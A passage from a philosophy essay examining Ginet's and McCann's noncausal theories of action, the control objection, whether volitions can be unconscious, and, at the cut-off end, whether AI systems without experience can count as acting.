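Ginet rejects the compromise for free actions. He argues that if earlier events cause an action without determining it, then whether it occurs is a matter of chance and so not up to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a contrary argument, that an action can have such causes while its agent still has genuine alternatives and is still its ultimate source. Ginet's argument is also awkward for his own view. If it is a matter of luck whether Ruth goes in when her desires make it merely likely, it is hard to see why it would be less a matter of luck when nothing makes it likely at all. Ginet could drop the requirement that free actions be uncaused without changing his account of the actish quality. McCann could not concede this as easily if he is right to suspect that the nature of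 willing prevents anything from causing it.

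## Whether an inner mark is enough to make an event an action

Suppose Ruth has an electrode in her brain. She neither wants nor intends to push anything, but a scientist switches on the current, which produces in her a volition to push with her right arm. The volition has the full actish quality, so it seems to her as if she is making it happen.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginet allows on page 9 of *On Action* that direct stimulation of someone's brain might produce an event with the actish quality even when she has no relevant desire or intention. By his criterion, the event would be her action. He could hardly avoid this result, since he takes the mark of action to be intrinsic.

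In Ginet's case, the scientist's current produces Ruth's volition directly, and nothing she wants or intends contributes to it. This differs from moving her arm by stimulating its nerves. It also differs from giving her a sudden desire to push and leaving the rest to her, in which case a causal theorist could say that she acted, since her own desire would have caused her to push.

### The control objection

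Randolph Clarke has used this case against Ginet in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One can set out his objection in three steps:

1. To act, even unfreely, is to exercise active control over what one does.
2. The feel of a mental event may be a sign that its subject is exercising active control over it, but the feel cannot constitute that control.
3. So the feel of a mental event cannot make it an action.

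The stimulated volition supports the second premise, because it feels to Ruth like her own doing even though the scientist seems to control it. Similarly, a fuel gauge is fairly reliable, but someone who tampers with the wiring can make it read full when the tank is empty.

Ginet can answer that not every feeling is like a gauge. If the scientist had produced an event that felt exactly like toothache, Ruth would have been in pain, even with perfect teeth, because feeling pain is enough for being in pain. But if the scientist had made it seem to her that she was seeing a tree, she would not have seen one, because seeing a tree also requires a tree. Much of the dispute is about whether acting is more like being in pain or more like seeing.

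The idea of control makes acting look more like seeing. A driver controls her car only if it would have gone a different way had she turned the wheel differently. That depends on the steering, not on how it feels to drive. Ruth's volition would have occurred whatever she had wanted or intended, so long as the current was on. Ginet could reply that the driver controls the car by doing something else, turning the wheel, and that people cannot control their volitions in this way without starting Ryle's regress. This is a good reply, because it shows that control over one's own willing, if it exists, must differ from control over a car. But it does not show that such control consists in a feeling.

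People's reactions to the case may also depend on details that should not matter. Suppose there is no scientist, and a stray discharge in Ruth's brain produces a volition to drum her fingers. People often drum their fingers for no reason they can name, and we usually count this as something they do. It is hard to see why the source of the current should make a difference. A causal theorist would have to say that ordinary drumming comes from a desire or intention too slight to notice, and that the stray discharge produces only an imitation of it.

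But a variation on the case is worse for Ginet. Suppose the scientist repeats the stimulation every ten seconds. Ruth resolves to keep still, but the volitions to push keep coming, and each seems to be her own doing. Ginet has to say that she acts against her resolution every time, like someone who has given up smoking and then lights a cigarette. It is very hard to believe that Ruth is the one doing the pushing, because unlike the smoker, who wants the cigarette, she wants only to sit still.

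### Acting and acting freely

Ginet's first defence is that an action need not be free. In the passage on Information Philosopher, he writes that the actish quality is sufficient for action but "entails nothing either way" about whether the action meets his requirement for freedom. The current made Ruth's volition inevitable, so she did not will freely, and she presumably isn't to blame if her arm knocks over a lamp. Anyone who objects to the case because the push was not up to Ruth can therefore still agree with Ginet.

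This explains some of the resistance, but the first premise covers unfree actions too. Someone who washes her hands compulsively may be unable to stop, yet she tests the water and scrubs harder where she thinks there is dirt. She has some control over the washing, and Ruth seems to lack even that much control.

Ginet's remarks suggest he would reject the first premise. He writes that his simple acts are "determined or controlled by me, provided they are free", and he makes no such claim for unfree ones. Ruth's stimulated volition would then be something she does without controlling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has also softened the premise. Its 2021 edition identifies acting, free or unfree, with exercising active control, but according to the current edition, philosophers often think that acting involves such control.

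John Hyman's theory of action, which Bianchi (2025) discusses in *On Action and Integration*, gives some independent support for rejecting the premise. Hyman counts ducking to avoid a blow, talking in one's sleep and crying out in pain as things that people do, though they seem to involve neither intention nor conscious control. If Hyman is right, the control objection assumes too narrow a view of action.

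In place of control, Hyman proposes that an action belongs to a whole human being, rather than just to some part of her, when it results from her cognitive and motor systems working together in the service of the whole organism. Bianchi objects that people can calculate in their heads or imagine a sunset without using the motor system. He proposes looking instead at how the brain's executive functions, which organise and direct other mental processes, bring the parts together. On either version, whether Ruth did anything depends on how the volition arose from the workings of her brain as a whole, so how it felt to her doesn't settle the matter. Ginet can use Hyman's doubts about control, but not this explanation of what makes an action someone's own.

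### What a free act requires

Ginet holds that an action is free if, until it occurred, the agent had it in her power to do something else instead, or nothing. Botham quotes this definition, from Ginet's work of the 1990s, in *Free Will*, a defence of agent causation. Ginet has changed his mind about whether a free action can be caused. His 1997 essay requires only that earlier events not causally necessitate the act, and Botham takes him to have still allowed, in 2002, that free acts could have causes that do not determine them. In *Can an Indeterministic Cause Leave a Choice Up to the Agent?* (2014), Ginet holds that free actions cannot be caused at all. He also requires that the agent not be under an irresistible compulsion.

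One of Botham's examples shows the difference the change makes. A demon called Screwtape wants a decent person to do something detestable, but the laws of nature prevent him from making the act inevitable. So he puts her into a state of mind, quite unlike her usual one, that makes the act 99.99 per cent likely, and he also gives the act its actish quality. The state of mind then causes the act. Leaving compulsion aside, Ginet's conditions apply to a simple mental event with the actish quality as follows.

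| What caused the event | Is it an action? | Is it free by the 1997 condition? | Is it free by the 2014 condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist's current, which made it inevitable | Yes | No | No |
| Screwtape's state of mind, which made it very likely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The later condition gives the better answer about Screwtape, since it is very odd to call his victim free because of one chance in ten thousand. But it also makes freedom harder to find, because brain processes would have to play no part in causing a volition, rather than just leave open whether it occurs. The 2014 essay considers how strong our reasons are for believing that uncaused actions might occur in nature.

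For Ginet, whether an event is an action depends on how it seems to its subject. The two conditions on freedom concern what led up to the event, so they do not affect whether it is an action. They require only that certain causes be absent. Clarke therefore argues that if noncausal theories fail as accounts of action, they also fail as accounts of free action. If Ruth had no control over the volition when the electrode produced it, it is hard to see how she would control the same volition if nothing caused it.

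### Making something happen by doing it

Timothy O'Connor argues that uncaused volitions are not under the agent's control. If nothing determines that Ruth's volition will occur, he reasons, then Ruth does not determine it either.

Ginet replies that Ruth determines her free volition by performing it. Botham quotes a passage in which Ginet compares two ways of describing how a pianist makes a C major chord sound. She does it by pressing three keys, which causes the sound. She also does it by making a C, an E and a G sound at the same time. This second "by" is logical rather than causal, because the three notes sounding together are the chord. Ginet thinks the "by" is also logical when Ruth makes her free volition occur by performing it.

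The comparison shows that someone can make something happen without causing it, so O'Connor cannot conclude that Ruth does not determine a volition just because it has no causes. But Ginet assumes that Ruth performs the volition, which is the point at issue in the control objection.

Botham raises a further difficulty by comparing two people whose circumstances and volitions are just alike, except that earlier events determine the first person's volition and not the second's. On Ginet's view, only the second person determines her own volition, but Botham can find nothing about her that would justify this claim. The fact that nothing else determines her volition does not show that she determines it.

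Ginet could compare the two to runners. A runner may win a race only because her one rival drops out. His absence doesn't make her faster, but it lets her win because she was already running. Similarly, the absence of a determining cause could matter because the second person was already acting. This makes Ginet's view consistent, but much then depends on the feel. To count Ruth's stimulated volition as an action, he has to reject the first premise of the control objection, or at least deny that it holds for unfree acts. To say that people control their free acts, he has to qualify the second premise, because on his view such control consists in the feel together with the absence of determining causes.

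### A decision from an electrode

The same case tests McCann's mark. Suppose Ruth is content where she is, and the current causes her to decide to leave the room. According to McCann, a decision is by nature something that the person making it means to make. Clarke doubts that an event could be intentional in this way regardless of its causes. But if it could, he thinks, brain stimulation could presumably produce such an event in Ruth, and it would still hardly be an exercise of her agency.

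In the earlier edition, Clarke also claims that intentionality without suitable causes cannot even partly constitute active control. This seems too strong, because intentionality could be one of two parts of control even if it isn't enough by itself.

McCann has an answer that Ginet lacks, because he thinks every basic act is spontaneous as well as intentional. If spontaneity excludes causes, as McCann suspects, no scientist can produce a decision. The current might still put the idea of leaving into Ruth's head, and she might then decide to leave. Or it might give her an intention to leave and the false impression that she had decided to.

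A drawback of this answer is that Ruth may be unable to tell a decision from the false impression of one, so she could be wrong about whether she has just done anything. The answer also means that intentionality alone does not distinguish an act, because if the current can give her everything but spontaneity, then spontaneity is what separates her acts from what merely happens in her mind.

Stewart Goetz, another noncausal theorist, commits himself to the view that McCann only suspects is true. Goetz thinks that to choose is to exercise a mental power, and that nothing can cause this exercise, because people are passive with respect to whatever a cause produces in them. He does not think that mental acts also need a special feel. Clarke replies, in a note that Botham quotes, that this passivity claim is not self-evident. If Ruth's beliefs and desires, together with her intention to make up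 her mind, cause her in the right way to acquire an intention to leave, that seems a good example of her being active. Botham points out that on Goetz's view, if earlier events determine everything that happens, nobody has ever performed a mental act, and people only seem to themselves to deliberate and concentrate. This is a surprising thing to be able to learn by thinking about what choosing is, and McCann has to accept something similar if he wants to dismiss the stimulated decision as impossible.

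### Whether control can be basic

Clarke also objects that McCann's appeal to irreducible spontaneity leaves active control unexplained. McCann denies that control consists in the agent's causing her act, or in her desires and intentions causing it. Saying that Ruth's decision was spontaneous in his sense seems to add little to saying that she made it.

This complaint is not decisive as it stands, because every theory of action leaves something unexplained. Causal theorists explain action in terms of causation, which many of them do not try to define, and agent-causal theorists rely on causation by a person. If acting is a basic feature of the world, it does not consist in anything more basic, and McCann cannot be faulted for not saying what it consists in.

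Still, McCann needs to show that what he calls spontaneity is a kind of control. According to the 2021 edition of the Encyclopedia, the best way to judge whether control could be basic may be to look at how people act for reasons, since they typically exercise control in response to reasons. This test is difficult for McCann because he has trouble explaining why people so often do what they have reason to do. If Ruth's spontaneous acts fitted her reasons only by coincidence, it would be strange to say that she controlled them.

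In *Free will and control* (2021), David Palmer defends the noncausal view against a version of the control objection that is about freedom. On this version, a person cannot control whether an uncaused action occurs, so an uncaused action cannot be free. Palmer identifies a background claim that control over action is plausibly a causal matter. Like Thomas Pink, he takes the exercise of active control to be fundamental, which the current edition of the Encyclopedia describes as controversial.

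Someone who takes this position can say that the objection misdescribes uncaused actions by treating Ruth's decision as an event that just happens, over which she would then need some control. If deciding is itself an exercise of control, she needs no further control over whether she decides. The assumption that control is causal comes from cases in which one thing controls another, as a thermostat controls temperature, and a person is not obviously related to her own decision in that way.

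This is probably the best reply available to a noncausal theorist, but it doesn't help Ginet. Someone who thinks that active control is basic can accept both premises of Clarke's objection, since she agrees that acting is exercising control and has no reason to think that a feeling could constitute something basic. She can therefore accept that the feel doesn't make an event an action. She denies only that the event's causes must be what makes it one. McCann can take the same position if he doesn't rest his case on intentionality alone. The control objection is therefore a serious threat to Ginet's criterion, but much less of one to noncausal theories in general.

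Derk Pereboom doubts that people have the free will that moral responsibility would require. According to *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he argues that noncausal theorists, who base free will on uncaused actions, have no plausible proposal about the control that responsibility requires. He makes a similar complaint about the rival view that mental events cause free actions without determining them. On that view, he thinks, the agent cannot settle whether a decision occurs. If he is right on both points, noncausal theorists could not explain that control by adding causes of this kind.

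### A real cause behind the feeling

Agent-causal theorists can also accept both premises, and they have a simple explanation of Ruth's case. On their view, it normally seems to her as if she causes her volitions because she does cause them. Control consists in her causing the volition, so the feeling that she causes it is a sign of control. When the electrode produces the volition, the feeling misleads her, just as an induced image of a tree would.

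According to Botham, Ginet admits in his 1997 essay that agent causation would let us take the actish quality literally, as a perception of something real. Ginet thinks this is why people are drawn, before reflection, to the idea that a person is the agent of such an event because she directly causes it. He rejects the idea because he thinks a person cannot be a cause in this way.

Causal theorists think Ruth's stimulated volition lacks the right kind of cause because her desires and intentions did not influence it. An agent-causal theorist might agree that the right kind of cause is missing, but say that Ruth herself could have caused the volition without any such influence. That view allows her to act for no reason at all, so it fits idle finger-drumming better than the causal theory does.

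Botham's criticism of Ginet is milder. He thinks a free action must have some part of which the agent is the ultimate source. He argues that the action of Screwtape's victim has no such part, though he doesn't deny that it is an action. He avoids talking about control because the word is too loose, since thermostats control temperatures and wires control the flow of electricity without acting freely. One can consistently accept Ginet's account of action and reject his account of freedom. But then a person can be the agent of a volition she did not cause, so agent causation no longer explains what makes it hers.

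The stronger agent-causal view makes it harder to explain how people know that they are acting. An electrode could make Ruth feel that she had caused a volition when she had not, so the feeling does not prove that she caused it. On Ginet's view she cannot make this mistake about a simple mental act, because seeming to be her doing makes it her doing. An agent-causal theorist could reply that the feeling can still give Ruth knowledge, just as a driver can know from the gauge that she has petrol although someone might have tampered with it. But the driver can also look in the tank, while nobody has an independent way to check whether a person, and not just something in her brain, caused her volition.

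## Whether a volition can be unconscious

A feeling might be present in every action even if it is not enough to make an event an action. Ginet's account implies that the feeling is present in every action, so one clear case of someone acting without it would refute the account.

Ginet could not dismiss the case by replying that his definition rules out unfelt volitions, because the definition only settles what he calls a simple mental act. A critic can avoid the word "volition" and describe a woman who is plainly pacing up and down, although nothing in her experience feels like her own doing. Ginet would have to say that she isn't doing anything, or give up the claim that every action has a felt act at its core. The case is less of a problem for McCann, because what he takes to mark a volition probably isn't a feeling. But it would be odd for the woman to mean to be pacing if she was not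 at all conscious of it.

### Three views of conscious willing

A volition can be conscious in two senses. In the sense that matters to Ginet, it is conscious if there is something it is like to have it. In the other sense, it is conscious if its subject is aware of it. Mele uses the second sense for decisions. According to Shepherd's *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Mele thinks that someone decides consciously when she is aware of performing the act throughout the brief time it takes.

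Mele and David Rosenthal both think that volitions can occur with or without consciousness. Mele's nearest equivalent to a volition is what he calls a proximal intention, an intention to do something now. On Rosenthal's general theory of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the person has a further thought, roughly that she is in that state. Since the further thought could be missing, any volition could occur unconsciously. The theory also raises a second problem for Ginet, because if a volition's being conscious consisted in its relation to another thought, its felt quality would presumably not be intrinsic to it.

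Bayne (2024) replies in *Against Unconscious Volition* that Rosenthal's theory doesn't follow from the truism that a conscious state is one we are conscious of. He borrows Ernest Sosa's comparison with smiling. People smile their smiles, but a smile is not something separate from the smiling. Being conscious of a volition might similarly just be having a conscious volition. Rosenthal also appeals to Benjamin Libet's timing experiments, in which the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, began about 350 milliseconds before people said they were aware of deciding to move. Bayne answers that this activity may be only an urge, or a by-product of how researchers average their recordings.

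Peter Carruthers goes further than Mele and Rosenthal, holding that conscious willing has no place in the human mind as it is actually built. According to Shepherd, Carruthers thinks that people discover their own decisions much as they discover other people's, by interpreting evidence. They have more evidence in their own case, including their inner speech and mental images, but no direct access to the decision. Carruthers adds that an event is not conscious if we lack such access to it, and concludes that nobody ever consciously decides to do anything. The Scientific American interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought* presents him as extending this to thought and judgement.

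If Carruthers is right, very little of what people do would count as action by Ginet's criterion. Silently saying "Shucks!" might still qualify as a simple mental act, since Carruthers allows direct access to inner speech, but opening a door in the ordinary way would not count as an action.

Carruthers draws much of his evidence from studies in which people sincerely give false explanations of what they did. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to judge which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the one on the right by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice. Shepherd points out that people can be aware of choosing even when they don't know what influenced the choice.

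A study by Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues in 1992 seems more threatening, because it interfered with the choice itself. Participants heard a click from a magnetic stimulator and then chose which index finger to move. When the device stimulated motor areas of the brain, 80 per cent of those who moved within 200 milliseconds moved the finger on the side opposite the stimulation, and they were not aware of its influence. Carruthers thinks the stimulation moved the finger and the participants only imagined that they had decided. But slower participants showed no such bias, so the stimulation may just have influenced a choice that was already close to being made. Shepherd claims only that Carruthers has not shown that people never decide consciously. That is enough for Ginet here, since on his view a volition can feel actish whatever influenced it.

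### Bayne's argument

Bayne defends the view closest to Ginet's, that volitions are always conscious, and he mentions *On Action* as an ally. But he doesn't make the feeling part of the definition. He starts from a looser description of volitions, as representations that initiate and guide behaviour, and argues as follows:

1. A volition belongs to the person, and not just to some part of her.
2. Whatever belongs to the person must be able to contribute to central coordination.
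3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordination.
4. So unconscious volitions are impossible.

The first premise relies on the contrast between what a person does and what parts of her do. Ruth eats an apple, but her stomach digests it. She decides to walk along a beach, but her brain performs the computations that steer her between the boulders. Bayne thinks it is self-evident that volition is more like eating than digesting, and Ginet and McCann would agree.

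Bayne's second premise is an account of what it is for something to belong to a person. He takes the idea of central coordination from Phillips's *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, and Phillips developed it from Tyler Burge's work. Roughly, a representation can contribute to central coordination if it can help guide what the person does in light of her judgements, intentions and desires. Burge used this availability as the typical sign that a representation belongs to the individual. But he denied that a representation must be conscious to belong to her, according to *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block 2016). So one can accept something close to Bayne's second premise and reject his conclusion.

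Bayne also needs a stronger claim than Phillips makes, namely that a representation belongs to someone only if it is available to central coordination. Shepherd and Mylopoulos, in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, note that Phillips treats such availability as our best evidence that a representation belongs to someone, and they propose that it is sufficient. The requirement Bayne needs is fairly plausible for volitions. It explains why it was hard to think of the volitions to push as Ruth's when the electrode kept producing them after she had resolved to sit still, since nothing she believed or wanted could affect them.

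This explanation doesn't help Ginet, because those volitions felt actish. On Bayne's account, a volition is Ruth's own because it is connected with the rest of her mind, and she has to be conscious of it only because that connection requires consciousness. Even if his argument succeeds, a causal theorist could accept it and say that every volition must be felt, but that the feeling isn't what makes it an act.

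### Whether coordination requires consciousness

Bayne accepts that he has to argue for the third premise. It would be true by definition if "conscious" meant available to the rest of the mind, but he is talking about experience. He begins with perception. Unconscious sensory information can speed up or slow down a person's responses, but he thinks she has to become conscious of it for it to bear rationally on what she judges and intends. He quotes Ned Block's remark that experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access, and suggests that the same holds for volition.

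Volition and perception may differ here. When Ruth sees a crack in the window, she learns something that might change her plans. Her volition to push carries out a plan she already has, so it may not need to be as available to the rest of her mind. Bayne could reply that the volition must remain open to correction. If someone shouts that the glass is about to break, Ruth has to be able to stop pushing. But this requires the warning to affect whatever is controlling her arm, which it could do even if she didn't feel the controlling state.

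Philosophers also disagree about how much a representation has to do to count as contributing. On Shepherd and Mylopoulos's modest test, a person can use a representation for guidance if it tends to contribute to her control over what she is doing, partly because it responds coherently to her intentions and the other states involved in that control, or because they respond coherently to it. They devised the test for perception, but one can apply it to volition too. Because the test doesn't mention experience, an unfelt volition could apparently pass it.

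Bayne can set a stricter standard than this, since he says only conscious representations can contribute directly, and he speaks of rational contact with a person's judgements and desires. A stricter standard makes the third premise easier to believe but the second harder, because a representation might then fail the standard and still help to control something the person is clearly doing. Bayne needs one standard that makes both premises true, and he doesn't specify one precisely enough for us to check whether it does.

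Even if Bayne found such a standard, his conclusion would be too strong for his evidence. He concludes that unconscious volitions are not possible, but he supports the third premise with evidence about how human minds handle information. Perhaps human minds can bring a volition together with beliefs and desires only by making it conscious, while differently organised minds could do so without any experience. Bayne says something similar when he sets up the question. Even if conscious and unconscious volitions are both possible in principle, he says, volition might have to be conscious in some cognitive architectures (basic ways of organising a mind) and might be unable to be conscious in others.

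He is clarifying what his opponents believe, not retreating from his own view, but the remark shows the gap in his argument. The evidence from perception supports at most the claim that human volitions are always conscious. Ginet's definition is supposed to cover every possible agent, whatever its architecture, which matters if it is to be applied to machines. Human cases that fit Ginet's view therefore can't prove it, however many there are, though a single human counterexample would refute it.

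Bayne also considers a challenge that Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos originally raised about perception. If beliefs, desires and emotions can be unconscious, why should volitions be an exception? Bayne answers that beliefs and desires are standing states, unlike volitions. He thinks a better comparison is with pains and judgements, which people may be just as reluctant to call unconscious. This is a reasonable answer, but it shows only that volitions need not be exceptional, not that they are conscious.

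### A hand that acts against its owner

A counterexample to Ginet would have to be unfelt and clearly something the person does. The anarchic hand seems to meet the first condition. Such hands have taken other people's food, grasped door knobs, lifted tea to the lips of a patient who knew it was too hot to drink, and grabbed the steering wheel while a patient was driving. Patients try to restrain the hand with their other hand. The movements have goals, so something in the patient must represent those goals and guide the hand. If guiding behaviour were enough for volition, whatever guides the hand would be an unconscious volition.

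Bayne agrees that the guidance is unconscious, because patients talk about the hand's movements as one might talk about someone else's. But he denies that it is a volition, because an object sets the hand off and the patient's knowledge and intentions make no difference to what it does. He contrasts this with a person who takes a doughnut at an office party despite a resolution to avoid sugar. She would keep her hands in her pockets if someone told her the doughnut was poisoned or offered her a million dollars to resist it. As far as Bayne knows, neither would affect an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to sit on it to stop it.

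Ginet would also deny that the patient is acting, because the movements do not seem to her to be her doing. The anarchic hand therefore doesn't refute him, but it gives him little support, because the movements lack both the feeling and the connection with the patient's other attitudes, and the absence of either could explain why we don't count them as hers.

Utilisation behaviour, which patients don't disown, might help to distinguish the two explanations. If these patients have ordinary experiences of agency, as Bayne suggested, Ginet should say that a patient who puts on a third pair of sunglasses is acting. The test Bayne applies to the anarchic hand makes this doubtful, because her wider goals have little influence on what she does. Her lack of protest suggests that Ginet is right about this case, though an opponent could say that it shows only what she believes.

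### Forgetting what one knows

Bayne thinks that action slips, in which people absent-mindedly do the wrong thing, support his third premise. In his example, a father, Pete, normally leaves his son Oscar at kindergarten before work. One summer day the kindergarten is closed, and Pete has to take Oscar to the office. Preoccupied with work, Pete parks the car and walks to the office, leaving Oscar asleep in the back, and Oscar dies from the heat. Pete was aware of parking and walking, so Ginet can say that Pete performed these acts in the ordinary way. But Pete's knowledge that Oscar was in the car did not influence these acts.

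The case shows that a person's conscious acts can sharply conflict with what they know and intend. Bayne accepts this, because he claims only that consciousness is necessary for coordination. He adds that if Pete's knowledge had produced a conscious thought at the right moment, Pete would surely not have left Oscar behind.

That is true, but Pete's knowledge was inactive as well as unconscious. A critic can say that it failed to guide him because nothing had activated it, and that an active but unconscious reminder might have made him turn round. To support Bayne's third premise, we would need a case in which an active, relevant representation failed to contribute only because the person was not conscious of it.

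### Pacing, doodling and practised skill

Absent-minded actions are a more serious problem for Ginet. People pace while lost in thought, doodle during meetings and tap their fingers while talking to a friend. Kent Bach called these minimal actions. They require no deliberation, but most people would say they are things we do. Bayne agrees, and points out that someone pacing would stop if she noticed a venomous snake in the corner. Her knowledge affects her pacing in a way it would not affect an anarchic hand.

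Bayne therefore cannot deny that she is acting. He says instead that her awareness of pacing stays outside the focus of her attention. This may well be right. But if his reason is that her pacing responds to her knowledge and so must be conscious, he is assuming the third premise. The snake example shows that the pacing is her action but not that she feels it, so it can support his conclusion only if there is separate evidence of a feeling.

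In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, Shepherd gives some evidence that trying can be unconscious. He often experiences himself as trying to take the steps he takes. But on a long walk, when his attention and efforts may be elsewhere, his legs seem to him to move more or less of their own accord. He thinks this is precisely because he doesn't experience trying to move them. He defines trying as directing effort, however slight, towards carrying out an intention, and says it need not be conscious.

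This report is particularly awkward for Ginet. Shepherd says that his legs seemed to move by themselves, not just that he failed to notice a feeling of making them move. His description is close to the one Ginet gives of an event that isn't an action. But Shepherd was surely walking. Ginet would probably reply that a longer step would have changed Shepherd's experience. It might have, but Shepherd could have noticed the difference by feeling the stretch in his leg, without any sense of willing the step.

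Ginet could suggest that Shepherd felt one volition when he set off and that it caused his later steps. But this would conflict with Ginet's view that a person wills each exertion while making it. It would also be hard to explain how Shepherd was still in control of the walk half an hour after his only volition.

Practised skill raises the same problem, because some researchers hold that experts have little or no awareness of the actions they perform. Bayne replies that experts, unlike patients with an anarchic hand, know what they are doing even when they are not attending to it. In his view, a beginner at the piano has to will the movement of each finger, but with training she comes to will a whole phrase, and the representations that guide her fingers become merely processes in her brain. She then has fewer volitions, but they are as conscious as they were when she was a beginner.

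This is a good description of what skill is like, but Ginet can't use it, because his pianist must have a felt volition for every note of a fast run. If Bayne is right about experts, all human volitions may be conscious, but Ginet would still be wrong about which volitions people have.

A critic can also ask why the representations guiding the pianist's fingers no longer belong to her. If the only reason is that she is no longer conscious of them, Bayne has assumed what he wants to show. Shepherd and Mylopoulos stress that skilled people deliberately train reflex-like habits and then use them flexibly. A pianist's finger movements respond to how loudly she means to play and to what the singer is doing. By Shepherd and Mylopoulos's modest test, the representations that guide her fingers could easily count as hers.

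### Movement that outruns awareness

In a 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people reached for a target that suddenly moved, and said "tah!" when they became aware that it had moved. Shepherd and Mylopoulos report that the word came more than 300 milliseconds after the hand had begun to change course. Starting to speak must take some of that time, so the gap in awareness was probably shorter. Still, vision seems to have redirected the hand before the participants were aware that the target had moved.

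Similar evidence comes from a woman known as DF, whose brain damage left her unable to recognise the shapes and orientations of objects. Asked to draw the angle of a slot, she seemed to guess at random, yet she could turn a card to the correct angle and post it through the slot. People with normal vision show a milder version of this effect. When two equal discs are surrounded by circles of different sizes, people judge one disc to be larger, but as they reach to pick up either disc, they open their fingers to nearly the right width. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued from such findings that "zombie systems", which work outside awareness, use vision to guide much of our action.

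All this is evidence of unconscious vision, not of unconscious volition, since a person can consciously will a movement without knowing what led her to will it. But the reaching experiment raises a difficulty for Ginet, who thinks a person guides her movement by willing, at each moment, a force in a certain direction. When the hand changed course, the force changed too, so Ginet has to say whether the participants willed that change.

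If they willed the change, Ginet has to say that they felt themselves redirecting the hand before they knew that the target had moved. This is possible, since the experiment recorded when they noticed the target's movement but not when they noticed their own. If they didn't will the change, then part of an ordinary reach happened without a volition. Ginet could perhaps allow this for small corrections, which might fall within the range of forces a person wills, but it is less plausible for a reach that ends somewhere else.

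In the debate about perception, Phillips treats such corrections as automatic, and so as the work of a subsystem rather than the person. Shepherd and Mylopoulos reply that the same movement can be automatic in one respect and under a person's control in another. They draw on Wayne Wu's view that someone who intends to reach for a cup controls whether she reaches for it, although the speed and path of her hand may be automatic. Shepherd similarly says that he can be aware of reaching for a mug but unaware of the adjustments he makes on the way. This suggests that people consciously will to reach for the cup and leave the exact forces to the motor system. Bayne could welcome that conclusion, but Ginet would have to revise his account of the content of volitions.

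Two studies of temporary paralysis are more directly about willing. In 1993 Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves with a drug that left them fully conscious, and tried to move their limbs. All reported strong sensations of effort. When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt the fingers straighten slightly. After the experimenters also cut off blood flow to block the remaining signals from the muscles, the illusions of movement disappeared but the experience of trying remained. In the same year Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett paralysed four volunteers. The volunteers were sure they had tried to move, and one said, "I know my brain tried," but they could find no particular sensation of effort in the muscles.

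Shepherd concludes that the experience of trying does not depend on feedback from the body. He also cites studies of surgical patients in which electrically stimulating a region towards the back of the brain produced a will or desire to move. A stronger current there made patients feel that they had moved, although they had not. Stimulating a motor region further forward produced urges that often felt as if a limb were about to move by itself, and a stronger current made the limb move. Shepherd takes the paralysis and stimulation studies to suggest that the brain activity behind the experience of trying is part of the activity that directs movement, rather than a later record of it.

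This partly supports Ginet, who also thinks that the felt act moves the body. But Shepherd claims only that when people experience trying, the experience is part of the trying. He can still say that on his long walks he tries to move his legs without experiencing the trying. The experiment with paralysed volunteers can't show whether trying is ever unfelt, because the experimenters had asked them to try and to attend to what it was like.

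### Unfelt, unattended or forgotten

Suppose Ruth has been pacing while thinking about her job offer. When someone asks her afterwards whether it seemed to her that she was making her legs move, she says no. She may have had no such feeling, had a faint one and paid it no attention, or had one and forgotten it. Only the first possibility would be a counterexample to Ginet.

David Armstrong described a long-distance truck driver who suddenly "comes to" and can't recall the last stretch of road. Bayne suggests that the driver may have been conscious of driving all along but remembered little of it. One could test this by interrupting drivers on the road instead of questioning them later. If they readily reported a sense of steering when interrupted, their later failure to recall the drive would look like forgetting.

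Interruption is less useful for telling an unfelt volition from an unattended one. The question directs Ruth's attention to her legs, so if she says yes, she may be reporting a feeling that began when she heard it. If she says no, she may have missed a feeling at the edge of her awareness. Asking her on many walks would help if her answers varied with, say, how tired she was or how uneven the ground was, since a feeling produced by the question should be there every time.

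Another approach would be to use an imaginary harness that could take over Ruth's legs without warning and move them exactly as she would have. If it took over while she was lost in thought and she noticed at once, this would suggest that she had felt the steps as her own until then. It would not prove it, because her brain might have detected the change unconsciously and only then made her aware of it. But if she never noticed, even after practice at attending to her walking, it would be hard to maintain that each willed step has a feeling that the mechanical steps lack.

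Shepherd and Mylopoulos describe a related pair of problems for research on perception. When someone denies having seen a shape, a sceptic about unconscious perception can say that she saw it faintly and wasn't confident enough to report it. Researchers can try to rule this out by using shapes that she can't detect better than chance. But then the sceptic can say that her visual system registered the shape but she didn't perceive it.

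Bayne has two replies to apparent cases of unconscious volition. He says that a person is faintly conscious of an action that clearly belongs to her, such as pacing, and that an action she clearly isn't conscious of, such as a movement of an anarchic hand, doesn't belong to her. Each verdict is plausible, and he gives separate reasons for the second. But together the verdicts leave very little room for a counterexample, so the lack of an accepted one is weak evidence that volitions are always conscious.

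Shepherd's long walks are probably the closest thing to a counterexample, but they are one philosopher's report, and he says he isn't sure how much to trust his own introspection. Ginet can still hold that Shepherd overlooked a feeling, though he would need a reason independent of his own theory. Brain recordings might eventually provide one. If the activity that accompanies felt trying also occurred during absent-minded walking, that would be some evidence of a faint feeling, although the same activity might occur unfelt. If it was missing, and the walker still slowed down for puddles and stopped for traffic, that would be evidence against Ginet's view. According to Shepherd, though, neuroscientists cannot yet tell the activity behind an experience of trying from the activity behind an urge to move or a feeling of getting ready.

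## Whether these accounts deny action to AI systems without experience

A walker lost in thought usually still feels something, even if only the wind, but an AI system might do long and complicated work without feeling anything. If so, Ginet's account implies that the system has not acted.

### The argument from Ginet's criterion

One can set out the implication as an argument:

1. Every action is, or begins with, a simple mental act of the agent's own.
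2. A mental event is a simple mental act only if it has the actish quality, which is phenomenal.
3. Nothing in a system without experience has a phenomenal quality.
4. So a system without experience never acts.

The argument is valid. If such a system acted, its action would be or begin with one of its own simple mental acts, and that act would have a phenomenal quality, which contradicts the third premise. The first premise needs the phrase "of the agent's own" because otherwise the volition of a person who typed an instruction could count as the beginning of the machine's action.

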